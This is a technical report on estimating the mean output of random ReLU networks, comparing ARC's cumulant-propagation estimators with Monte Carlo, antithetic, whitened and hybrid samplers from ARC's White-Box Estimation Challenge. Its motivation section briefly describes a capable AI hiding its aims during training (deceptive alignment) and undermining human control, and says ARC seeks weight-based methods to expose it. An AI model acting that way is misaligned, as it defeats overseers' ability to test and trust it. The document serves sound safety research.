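# Sampling baselines and hybrid estimators for the expected output of a neural network

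## The estimation problem, the cost of sampling and the public contest

The expected output of a neural network is the average of its output over all the inputs it might receive, with each input weighted by how likely it is. Machine learning relies heavily on averages of this kind, including the loss that training tries to reduce and the probability that a system fails. Practitioners nearly always estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw random inputs, run the network on each and average the results, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, can also try to calculate the average from them, much as one can use a formula for an integral instead of evaluating the function at thousands of random points.

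An analytic estimator computes an approximate expected output without running any inputs through the network. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, reported in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that such an estimator beats plain Monte Carlo on sufficiently wide networks with random weights. Plain Monte Carlo averages over independent random inputs, and statisticians have better samplers. Hybrid estimators also run the network on samples, but use an analytic approximation to reduce the error. It is less clear whether analytic estimators beat these better samplers and hybrids, and most of the evidence comes from a public contest that ARC launched, also in May 2026.

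### The network and its mean output

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network. A vector x of n numbers goes in. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by an n × n matrix of weights, then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero:

h⁽⁰⁾ = x,  h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)  for l = 1, …, L.

The width is n and the depth is L. Each entry of a layer's vector is a neuron, and its value is an activation. These networks have no bias terms, which are constants added at each neuron, so "bias" below has its statistical meaning. A forward pass runs a single input through all L layers.

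The networks are untrained. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which is called He initialisation. ReLU removes about half of the squared size of a layer's values, and the factor of 2 makes up for this. *Problem Setup*, published by the contest's host platform AIcrowd, explains that this keeps activations from exploding or vanishing across many layers. Each entry of the input x is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

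Once the weights exist, they stay fixed. The target is the mean output of that one network over random inputs,

μᵢ = E[hᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾(x)],

for each of the n neurons in the last layer. Wu and colleagues add one more weight matrix after the last ReLU. The contest leaves it out, and ARC considers the difference immaterial.

Physicists would call this a quenched average; an annealed average would also be taken over the weights. The annealed version of ARC's problem is trivial, because the weights in the final matrix are as likely to be positive as negative, so the average over all networks is exactly zero. The difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate the average for one particular draw of the weights.

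The mean output of each neuron in the first layer has an exact formula. If w is the row of weights that feeds a neuron, then w·x is normal with standard deviation ‖w‖, and the mean of its positive part is ‖w‖/√(2π). But the outputs of the first ReLU are not normal, and every neuron in the second layer mixes all of them, so no closed form exists from there on. An analytic estimator has to approximate, and the error of each approximation carries into the next layer.

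### Bias, variance and the price of a sample

Write m for an estimate of a true mean μ. If the method uses random draws, m varies from one run to the next and has an expected value E[m] of its own. The mean squared error (MSE) is the expected value of (m − μ)². Split m − μ into (m − E[m]) + (E[m] − μ) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because m − E[m] does, which leaves

MSE = Var(m) + (E[m] − μ)².

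The variance measures how far the estimate scatters around its own centre, while the bias, E[m] − μ, is the error that every repetition shares. Now suppose that m is an average over N independent samples, each with variance v. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance Nv. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². With b for the bias,

MSE = v/N + b².

Plain Monte Carlo has no bias, so its only error term is v/N, and halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. A deterministic analytic estimator has no variance, so its whole error is b². Hybrid estimators can have both terms. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes a contest entry with an error of 4.73×10⁻⁶ at one sample count and 3.73×10⁻⁶ at roughly twice that count. Pure sampling error would have fallen by about half. Fitting the formula to the two measurements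 gives a squared bias of 2.81×10⁻⁶, or 59 per cent of the first measurement. More samples would not reduce that part, which is why b² is also called the bias floor.

Samples cost computation, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix takes n² multiplications and nearly as many additions, so a forward pass costs about 2n²L FLOPs. The ReLUs add a negligible nL. If each sample costs c and the budget is B, then N = B/c, and plain Monte Carlo reaches an error of about

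vc/B.

At a fixed budget, then, a better sampler has to lower v or c. Most of the statistical literature is about v, but c can be lowered too. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used a faster method of matrix multiplication to cut the compute counted against a contest entry by about a third, and the error stayed the same to three digits.

The contest's first prize round used networks of width 256 and depth 32, with a budget B of 2.72×10¹¹ FLOPs for each. One pass takes c = 2 × 256² × 32 = 4,194,304 FLOPs, so the budget allows about 65,000 passes. (This assumes 32-bit numbers, since the contest counts double the FLOPs for 64-bit ones.) The variance v has to be measured. *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* reports about 0.0405 per sample on the contest's public networks, which makes vc/B 6.24×10⁻⁷.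 The contest's reference error for Monte Carlo is 6.47×10⁻⁷, less than 4 per cent higher. A plain sampler that uses the whole budget is therefore off by about 0.0008 on a typical neuron, while the means themselves are typically a little under 1 in size.

Such close agreement should not be expected in general, because v depends on the networks measured. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports an error of 1.17×10⁻⁵ for plain Monte Carlo with 5,000 samples, averaged over 100 networks of the same shape, which implies a v of about 0.058. *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong* (amalgonim, 2026) reports 8.76×10⁻⁶ with 6,178 passes on 24 networks, which implies a v of about 0.054. The full-budget error would then be 9.0×10⁻⁷ or 8.3×10⁻⁷, respectively. The baseline error thus varies by up to 40 per cent with the choice of networks, so a ratio between two methods means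 little unless both ran on the same ones.

### The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its long-run goal is to answer questions such as whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not settle that, since a capable system may not be fooled by staged temptations. ARC therefore wants "white-box" methods, which use the network's weights. These are hard to build for trained networks, even tiny ones. ARC is betting that researchers can first learn to handle random networks and then work out how to adapt the methods with each step of training.

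Contestants do not have to share that bet. The opening post, AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026), lists sampling, white-box analysis and hybrids among the permitted methods, and the organisers encourage contestants to use language models as much as they like. The Alignment Research Center says it expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

A contestant submits a program. For each test network, the program receives the weights and a FLOP budget and returns an estimated mean for every neuron in every layer. Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. The true means are unknown, so the grader compares the estimates with averages over a billion random inputs. These averages also have a sampling error, again v/N. AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* puts v at about 0.18 for networks of depth 8, which gives an error of about 2×10⁻¹⁰,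 far below that of any method mentioned so far.

The contest had a warm-up, then two phases with prizes of $50,000 and $100,000. The last two rows of the table follow from the formula 2n²L.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | opened 28 May | opened 18 June | closes 17 October |
| Width × depth | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Budget per network, FLOPs | 6.8×10¹⁰ | 2.72×10¹¹ | 2⁴¹ ≈ 2.199×10¹² |
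| FLOPs per forward pass | 1.05 million | 4.19 million | 33.6 million |
| Passes the budget pays for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | 65,536 |

So the organisers changed the shape of the network but kept the position of a plain sampler almost constant. The figure of 65,000 samples is also consistent with AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), which puts the budget at about 15,000 times less than the sampling behind the reference means, since those means used a billion samples and a billion divided by 65,000 is a little over 15,000.

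Greater depth made Phase 1 harder for existing analytic methods, and its best entries tended to be variations on sampling. AIcrowd explained in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods similar to ARC's own would be more competitive. This is reasonable for a sponsor that wants progress on a particular approach, but it also means that neither phase's results describe neural networks in general.

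The ranking uses an adjusted score, which AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* defines for each network as

score = MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation used. Lower is better, and the grader averages the score over all the test networks. The entry by skye_nygaard had a raw error of 2.416×10⁻⁷ on the public test networks and used 64 per cent of the budget, so it scored 1.55×10⁻⁷. Using less than a tenth of the budget brings no further discount. A program that exceeds the budget has its predictions for that network replaced by zeros and gets no discount at all, which is ruinous, since the error of an all-zero prediction is about 0.9 at depth 32.

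For plain Monte Carlo, this score does not depend on the sample count N, provided the run uses at least a tenth of the budget. The error is v/N and the share of the budget used is cN/B, so their product is vc/B. The value 6.47×10⁻⁷ can therefore serve as the reference for adjusted scores as well as for raw error at full budget. One contestant calculated vc/B as 3.7×10⁻⁷ and presented it as a limit. In the forum thread *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, the organisers accepted the arithmetic for plain sampling but rejected the inference to other methods. N does not cancel for a hybrid that uses a fixed amount of compute for its analytic part, and a purely analytic method has no N.

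One copy of AIcrowd's challenge page has 0.5 in the formula instead of 0.1. That page also lists the warm-up's 256 × 8 networks and a budget of about 3.4×10¹⁰, half the warm-up's final budget, so the 0.5 belongs to an early version of that round. The scoring documentation already had 0.1 while the warm-up shape was in use, contestants' reports on Phase 1 use 0.1, and AIcrowd's list of changes for Phase 2 does not include a change to this value.

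Phase 2 did change how C is counted. A library called flopscope counts the operations a program carries out through it. In Phase 1 a program could also compute outside the library, and the grader converted the time this took into FLOPs at 10¹¹ per second. Phase 2 forbids outside computation and allows 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. The counter is not tamper-proof, as ARC warned at the start, and the organisers can disqualify a program that evades it.

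Leaderboard scores are also provisional because, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), final decisions rest on a private evaluation round with a fixed version of flopscope. The private re-evaluation of Phase 1 was still under way when AIcrowd announced Phase 2.

### How far to trust the contestants' reports

Most published evidence on samplers and hybrids for these networks consists of forum posts and PDFs by contestants, without peer review. The leaderboard scores they quote are the most reliable part, since AIcrowd's grader computed them and its staff can inspect the code. Nearly every comparison between techniques comes from experiments that contestants ran on their own machines, and language models wrote and ran a large share of these. The contestant skye_nygaard, who is unusually frank about this, personally checked the graded figures and the integrity of the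 files, but states that models wrote much of the code and offers the description of the method as a reading of that code, not a proof.

An outside reader can spot some errors. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* says its team long believed that their analytic estimator beat sampling because they had misread a table in the starter kit. When they ran both through the official scorer, sampling won by a factor of 4.4 according to the text, but nearer 7 according to the write-up's table of errors. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* claims a 6.3-fold improvement over plain Monte Carlo, assuming that plain Monte Carlo scores 2.8×10⁻⁶. That is almost exactly the value of vc/B with the warm-up's variance of 0.18, so the team probably carried the number over from the shallower networks. Their graded score of 4.47×10⁻⁷ is better than the Phase 1 reference of 6.47×10⁻⁷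 by a factor of about 1.4.

Small differences on the leaderboard also deserve little weight. amalgonim estimates the standard error of a public score at 8 per cent. The 50 public test networks also look easier than average. A contestant's survey of the write-ups, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a test in which only 0.19 per cent of random draws from the full public set had a mean error as low as that of these 50. According to the survey, the published methods are a selected sample. One contestant found 864 graded submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all with no public description, and the leaders of Phase 1 had published nothing when the survey appeared in August.

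## The case for estimating from the weights without samples

A sampling estimate uses only the results from the inputs tried. ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how inefficient this can be. Suppose that a system fails only if three conditions hold at once, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the system's internals show the three to be independent. The probability of failure is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it takes about 10¹⁸ random inputs to observe a failure. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply them.

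Real networks will not divide into parts so neatly, and ARC expects their structure to be too complex for people to understand. It therefore wants an algorithm that takes a formal description of the structure, perhaps as long as the network itself, and uses it to estimate the network's expected output.

ARC's other reason, which also motivates its contest, is that a capable system may behave well on every input its developers try. Researchers call this deceptive alignment if the system is hiding other aims during training. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), good estimates from the weights should expose even such a system. This is still a hope, because the results so far are for random networks, which ARC compares to the base case of a proof by induction.

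ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume that the behaviour it has not seen resembles the behaviour it has. Suppose a first rough analysis of a function of n bits puts its average at 0, but the function then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it corrects only the hundred known cases and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. This seems perverse if the function always outputs 1, but ARC responds that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator should be given that explanation.

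Under the rule, "mechanistic" is slightly broader than "analytic", because a mechanistic estimator may run some inputs through the network, even random ones, as long as it does not generalise from them. ARC's algorithms for random networks do not run any inputs through the network.

### One layer of covariance propagation

Covariance propagation carries a vector μ of estimated means and a matrix Σ of estimated covariances from layer to layer. For the input, μ = 0 and Σ is the identity matrix. The method then takes two steps at each layer.

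The first step is linear. If h has mean μ and covariance Σ, the pre-activations z = Wh have mean and covariance

m = Wμ,  S = WΣWᵀ.

This step adds no error of its own. The algorithm then approximates z as Gaussian. Each entry of z is a sum of n terms with random weights, so by the central limit theorem z should be close to Gaussian in a wide network.

Write σᵢ for √Sᵢᵢ and αᵢ for mᵢ/σᵢ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The mean after the ReLU is

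μ′ᵢ = mᵢΦ(αᵢ) + σᵢφ(αᵢ),

and the variance is the mean square minus the square of that mean:

Σ′ᵢᵢ = (mᵢ² + σᵢ²)Φ(αᵢ) + mᵢσᵢφ(αᵢ) − (μ′ᵢ)².

Both are exact for a Gaussian. For two different neurons the algorithm uses a cheaper approximation,

Σ′ᵢⱼ ≈ Φ(αᵢ)Φ(αⱼ)Sᵢⱼ.

Φ(αᵢ) is the probability that neuron i is active. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so Φ(αᵢ) is also its average slope, and the covariance between two neurons is multiplied by both of their average slopes.

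The approximation is the first term of an infinite series in powers of Sᵢⱼ that gives the exact Gaussian covariance. In the first layer at width 256, σᵢ² is about 2 and mᵢ is 0, so each neuron is active half the time. Two pre-activations typically have a covariance of about 2/√256 = 0.125, for which the approximation gives a covariance of 0.031 after the activation. The next term would add about 0.0006, or 2 per cent of the first term, and this percentage falls as the width grows.

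The same shortcut fails for the variances, because Sᵢᵢ does not shrink with width. It gives 0.5 where the exact value is 0.68. Wu and colleagues tested a version that used the shortcut for the variances. The error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the method performed worse than plain Monte Carlo.

After the last layer, the algorithm returns μ. The whole calculation takes about 7n³L FLOPs, equal to 3.5n forward passes, or roughly 900 at width 256. A simpler version, mean propagation, replaces the covariance matrix with a single number, the average variance, and takes about as many FLOPs as two forward passes.

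### What higher cumulants add

From the second layer on, the Gaussian assumption is not quite right. ReLU outputs are skewed, with a spike at zero and a tail to the right, and a weighted sum of n of them keeps a little of that shape. Cumulants measure it. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones the covariances. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means,

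κ[X, Y, Z] = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])].

Higher-order cumulants have longer formulas. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so a distribution's cumulants of those orders together describe how far it departs from a Gaussian.

Cumulant propagation with maximum order K carries all of them up to that order. Those of order r form an array with nʳ entries, and the linear step multiplies this array by W along each of its r axes. At the ReLU, the extra cumulants correct the Gaussian formulas. If κ₃ is the third cumulant of pre-activation i, the general formula that Wu and colleagues derive gives

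μ′ᵢ = mᵢΦ(αᵢ) + σᵢφ(αᵢ) − αᵢφ(αᵢ)κ₃/(6σᵢ²) + …

The correction is small because κ₃ is small. Wu and colleagues prove that the cumulants of distinct neurons typically shrink by a factor of √n with each additional order, so covariances are of order 1/√n and third cumulants are of order 1/n. An algorithm that drops the third cumulants therefore makes errors of order 1/n and squared errors of order 1/n². In general, tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ.

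Cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as κ[zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ, zⱼ], are larger than the others of their order by a factor of √n. When K is odd, the algorithm must therefore also track one number that summarises these cumulants at order K + 1. In mean propagation, where K = 1, this number is the average variance.

In experiments with ReLU networks, the error followed 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough. In narrow networks, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

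### What the theorems guarantee

To reach a squared error of 1/nᴷ, plain Monte Carlo needs on the order of nᴷ samples at n² operations each, or nᴷ⁺² operations in total. The basic form of cumulant propagation takes nᴷ⁺¹. For K ≥ 3, a factorized form stores the largest array as a product of smaller ones and gives the same answer in time nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with independent Gaussian weights, in the limit of large width n. Let ε² be the target for the mean squared error, averaged over random networks. By the first theorem, the basic algorithm reaches the target in time O(n²/ε²), the same order as plain Monte Carlo. By the second, the factorized algorithm needs only O(n/ε²), a factor of n less, provided that ε² = O(1/n²).

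These bounds look weaker than the operation counts just given because K must be a whole number. If ε² is just below 1/nᴷ⁻¹, the algorithm has to go up to order K and is then much more accurate than required. The condition on ε arises for a similar reason. When ε² is slightly below 1/n, mean propagation is not accurate enough, and covariance propagation takes n³ operations, far more than n/ε² ≈ n².

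Both theorems assume a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect the proofs can be extended to it with more work. Both theorems also require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, since K would otherwise grow without limit.

For any fixed depth, then, the analytic estimator beats sampling at some width, but the theorems do not give that width. The constants depend on the depth, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The theorems also do not cover the case where the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. It is an open problem whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in that case, and a contest with fixed networks is closer to it than to the limit in the theorems.

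### The experiment at width 256

The main experiment used ReLU networks with width 256 and four hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran several variants of cumulant propagation with K from 1 to 4 on five random networks and compared the results with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single forward pass. In these units, plain Monte Carlo with N samples has an expected error of exactly 1/N, so the reference averages have an expected error of about 6×10⁻¹¹.

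Cumulant propagation beat plain Monte Carlo at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in the best cases by a factor of more than 100. For the factorized variants at this depth, Wu and colleagues put the usual advantage at a factor of around 10 to 100. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

A cumulant array is symmetric, so most of its entries are duplicates, but the program computed them all. Wu and colleagues therefore scaled the FLOP counts down to what a program that skipped the duplicates would need. For wide networks, this reduces the count for the linear step to 7/18 of the full amount at third order and 5/32 at fourth order. The adjustment is legitimate for comparing algorithms, but nobody had written the more efficient program, and sampling often did better when the methods were compared by actual running time.

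The choice of baselines matters more here. The comparison included only two samplers, plain Monte Carlo and Sobol sequences, a standard quasi-Monte Carlo method that improved on plain Monte Carlo by a factor of 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues did not test antithetic pairs, whitening or a hybrid. ARC expects to beat those too, on theoretical grounds.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well as plain Monte Carlo. In its main version, a network M with parameters θ takes two inputs: a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle holds that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε

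E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the error of an average over 1/ε² random inputs. G must also be mechanistic, and it may take at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run those inputs through the network. Without the context, π could contain the answer. With random contexts there are too many answers to list, so π has to describe the network's structure. For random MLPs, the weights are the context, θ is empty and no explanation is needed.

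ARC supports the principle with an argument about coincidence. Suppose a rough analysis of a logical circuit gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the gap is too large to be chance, something must cause it. Two parts of the circuit may share an input, and the explanation can include this fact. For example, (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) is true for one input in eight, but an analysis that treats the two halves as independent gives one in sixteen. Or perhaps only ten input bits affect the output, and more of their 1,024 possible settings happen to give 0 than 1. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator checks all 1,024 settings. If it has time for only 512, it will do only somewhat better than sampling. This is why ARC states the principle in terms of matching sampling, not beating it.

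The evidence consists of particular cases. In addition to its methods for wide random MLPs, ARC reports mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for estimating the volume of an intersection of random half-spaces, the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. All of these results are averages over random instances. ARC has no complete solution for a trained network, and Wu and colleagues themselves call the general conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate a chess-playing network's win rate against another network without having them play.

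A serious objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Weights scrambled in this way would be useless to an analytic estimator on its own. ARC's researcher accepts this, which is one reason ARC wants to construct the explanation while the network trains, before anything can hide the structure. Another version of the principle therefore requires that finding the explanation take no longer than training did, up to a constant factor.

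### Does the principle cover every sampler?

In the comments on ARC's 2025 post, a reader objected that "random sampling" meant only simple Monte Carlo, and that samplers with lower variance exist. Eric Neyman, who wrote the post, replied that a mechanistic estimator should beat all of them. He argued that better samplers gain their advantage from structure in the function, and that a mechanistic estimator can use the same structure.

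He also sketched a derivation. Let Est(M, r) be any unbiased sampler, where r is the string of random numbers it uses, and let M′ be a network that takes r as input and outputs Est(M, r). Because the sampler is unbiased, the average output of M′ over random r equals the average output of M. Applying the matching sampling principle to M′ with ε = 1 gives a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampler. Its squared error is at most the variance of M′, which is the sampler's mean squared error.

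The construction also extends to samplers with some bias. If Est has variance V and bias b, the squared difference between the mechanistic estimate and the sampler's mean is at most V, so the estimate's squared error from the truth is at most 2(V + b²), twice that of the sampler. But the construction depends on the principle, which is a conjecture, and the principle has to hold for M′, not just M.

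With antithetic pairs, M′ outputs the average of M(x) and M(−x), so it consists of two copies of one network with identical weights. The theorems of Wu and colleagues assume independent weights, so they do not cover M′. Covariance propagation returns the same estimate for both copies because x and −x have the same distribution, so its estimate for M′ is the same as for M. Its error is therefore unchanged, while the sampler it has to match has improved. A better mechanistic method may exist, but the derivation does not show how to find it.

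For a more elaborate sampler, M′ also includes the sampler's program and any choices it makes as it runs. The estimator may then need an explanation of how that program interacts with the network, even though a random MLP alone needs none. Neyman said only that the result "almost follows", because the principle allows a different estimator for every architecture, and each combination of sampler and sample count defines a new M′. Beating all samplers with one method would require a single estimator that works for every such M′.

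Constant factors are a more practical problem. Under the principle, the mechanistic estimator can take any constant multiple of the sampler's time. For a sampler whose error falls as 1/N, ten times the time cuts the error to a tenth. An estimator that needs ten times the sampler's time to match it could therefore satisfy the principle and still have ten times the sampler's error at equal compute, which would be a large disadvantage in a contest with a fixed compute limit.

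For random MLPs, ARC has a stronger argument that does not need the conjecture. Under the second theorem's conditions, the advantage of estimating from the weights over plain Monte Carlo grows in proportion to the width n. A sampler that improves on plain Monte Carlo by the same factor at every width must therefore do worse than the weight-based estimator once the network is wide enough. At width 256, the measured advantage was around 10 to 100, so a sampler that improved on plain Monte Carlo tenfold would match the weight-based estimator at the low end of that range.

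Hybrids count as sampling under ARC's distinction. The rule against generalising from observed behaviour explicitly extends to averaging complicated objects derived from the network over samples. The difference between a network's output and an analytic approximation to it is such an object. Another commenter on the 2025 post questioned the distinction, arguing that using structure helps with or without sampling. ARC's own example of the three conditions supports this, since the method that needed three million inputs instead of 10¹⁸ still used sampling.

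## The case for better sampling: mirrored, rescaled and stratified inputs

ARC compared its estimators mainly with plain Monte Carlo, which AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* also suggests to contestants as a baseline or sanity check. It is a weak baseline because it doesn't correct for random differences between a batch of inputs and their distribution, which is known exactly. The distribution is symmetric, with mean zero and identity covariance, but a batch of 5,000 random inputs has these properties only roughly. For example, the average of each coordinate is typically off by 0.014, and such errors carry through to the estimate. Correcting the batch takes far less compute than running it through the network.

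### Mirrored inputs

The simplest correction is to pair each input x with its mirror image −x. Both have the same distribution, so the average output over these antithetic pairs is still unbiased, and the inputs in the batch have a mean of exactly zero.

The gain in the first layer has an exact formula. A neuron's pre-activation z is normal with mean 0 and some standard deviation σ. The mirrored input gives −z, and

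ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

The average of ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) is |z|/2. Since |z| has variance σ²(1 − 2/π), the pair average has a quarter of that, 0.091σ². A single ReLU(z) has mean square σ²/2 and mean σ/√(2π), so its variance is 0.341σ², and the average of two independent draws has variance 0.170σ². Both averages take two passes, so pairing cuts the variance by a factor of about 1.9 for the same number of passes. Pairing also saves a little computation because ReLU(−z) equals ReLU(z) − z, so one multiplication by the first weight matrix serves both inputs.

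Deeper in the network the gain shrinks. Any function of x is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when x does, and an even part, which does not. The odd part cancels within each pair. The even part is the same for both members, so N passes provide only N/2 independent values of it. If the odd part makes up a share s of the variance, the gain is

1/(2(1 − s)),

and pairing is useless at s = ½. In the first layer, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and s is 73 per cent.

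The reason s falls with depth lies in how similar the activations of two inputs become. Suppose that two vectors entering a very wide random layer have cosine similarity ρ. The vectors that leave it then have similarity

T(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ]/π,

a known formula that ely2sh (2026), in *The missing basis was not the mechanism*, uses to analyse sets of sample points. Two independent inputs start with a similarity near 0, because random directions in 256 dimensions are almost perpendicular. A mirrored pair starts at −1, and T(−1) = 0. So after one layer a mirrored pair is where two independent inputs were at the start, and from then on it stays exactly one layer behind them. For independent inputs the similarity is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.97 after 32, and a lag of one layer matters less and less on the way up. Iterating the formula gives gains from pairing of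 1.88 at one layer, 1.53 at two, 1.31 at four, 1.18 at eight and 1.05 at 32.

Those figures are for infinitely wide networks, and measurements at width 256 and depth 32 disagree. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a gain of 1.33. amalgonim reports 1.007, replacing an earlier figure of 3.65 that came from a comparison with unequal numbers of passes. amalgonim's separate breakdown of the variance puts s at 56 per cent, which implies a gain of 1.13. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) reports 1.45, but that figure also includes the effect of fixing the input length. The spread looks too wide for chance alone, but all four gains are well below 1.9.

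### Inputs of a fixed length

A ReLU network without bias terms has a convenient property. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Write x = ru, where r is the length of x and u its direction. For a normal input these are independent, so

E[f(x)] = E[r] · E[f(u)].

The mean length E[r] has a closed form and equals 15.984 at width 256. A sampler can therefore rescale every input to this length and estimate only the average over directions. The rescaling takes almost no extra computation and introduces no bias.

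Rescaling the inputs brings only a small benefit because their lengths hardly vary in n = 256 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. This variation contributes roughly μ²/(2n) to the variance of an output with mean μ, or 0.0018 if μ² is about 0.9, as it is at depth 32. The total variance is about 0.04, so removing this contribution should bring a gain of 4 or 5 per cent. amalgonim measured 4.4 per cent in one comparison and 1.4 per cent in another.

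### Whitening

Whitening corrects the covariance of the batch. Let X be a matrix with M random inputs as its rows. Compute

G = XᵀX/M,

factor it as G = LLᵀ with L lower triangular (the Cholesky factorisation), and replace X by XL⁻ᵀ. The covariance of the new batch is L⁻¹GL⁻ᵀ, which is exactly the identity. Adding the mirror image of every row then makes the mean exactly zero without disturbing the covariance. For such a batch the sample average of any quadratic function of the input is exact, and so is that of any odd function.

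Forming G takes on the order of Mn² operations, and factoring it takes on the order of n³. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* puts the total at 1.6×10⁸ FLOPs, compared with 4.3×10¹⁰ for the forward passes. amalgonim, whose runs were smaller, puts it at 1.7 per cent of the compute. The program can multiply L⁻ᵀ into the first weight matrix instead of transforming the inputs. M must be at least n, because with fewer inputs G is singular and the factorisation fails. In that case the program should fall back to plain pairs. At width 256 the method needs at least 256 pairs, a small fraction of what the contest's budget allows.

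Whitening adds a small bias because each transformed input depends on all the others. For example, if we draw N standard normal numbers in one dimension and rescale them so that their mean square is exactly 1, the average of their fourth powers has expected value 3N/(N + 2) instead of the true value, 3. In general, the bias falls as 1/N, so its square falls as 1/N² and is small in large batches compared with the variance, which falls as 1/N.

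*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes the clearest test of both corrections, the ablation behind submission 324497. Each version used 5,000 passes on the same 100 public networks.

| Sampler | Raw error | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.17×10⁻⁵ | |
| Antithetic pairs | 8.81×10⁻⁶ | 1.33 |
| Antithetic pairs, whitened | 4.18×10⁻⁶ | 2.1 |

Together, the two corrections reduced the error by a factor of 2.8. Averaged over all layers, whitening alone reduced it by a factor of 2.7, probably because the early layers are closer to quadratic functions of the input. The submitted version used 10,000 passes and had a raw error of 2.42×10⁻⁶.

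amalgonim found a similar gain from whitening, 2.00 ± 0.32, but also derived a ceiling that seems to rule out a combined gain of 2.8. In eight networks, quadratic terms carried 18 per cent of the variance and even terms of degree four and above carried 26 per cent. Pairs and whitening do not touch the latter, so they could gain at most 1/(2 × 0.26), or 1.9. The conflict may come from the way of averaging. amalgonim's own best sampler has a stated gain of 1.755, which appears to be a geometric mean over individual networks. The average errors in the same comparison are 8.76×10⁻⁶ and 3.62×10⁻⁶, a factor of 2.4. This suggests that the networks with the largest errors gain most, and it is the average error that the contest scores.

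A two- to threefold gain is well worth the extra work, but it is much smaller than the 10- to 100-fold gain over plain Monte Carlo that Wu and colleagues' estimator usually achieved at depth four. Pairs and whitening should do better at that depth than at 32. The infinite-width formula gives a combined gain of about 4 for four layers and only 1.3 for 32. The latter is well below the measured gain, so the formula is a rough guide at best. Even so, the two corrections would probably narrow the estimator's lead at depth four without closing it.

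### Matching moments inside the network

The same idea extends to the first layer's activations, whose exact means are known. A program can shift the sampled activations so that their average equals ‖w‖/√(2π) for every neuron. amalgonim gained 5.5 per cent from this, and ely2sh about 3 per cent offline and 0.8 per cent in graded submissions. (Such a shift is a simple kind of control variate.)

Corrections at one layer cannot achieve much more. amalgonim replaced the sampled means at a single layer with the true ones, which reduced the final error by a factor of 1.11 at the input and 48.6 at layer 30. From the differences between successive layers, amalgonim found that each contributes only 2 to 4 per cent of the error, so a sampler that is exact in the first layer still makes nearly all of its error in the other 31.

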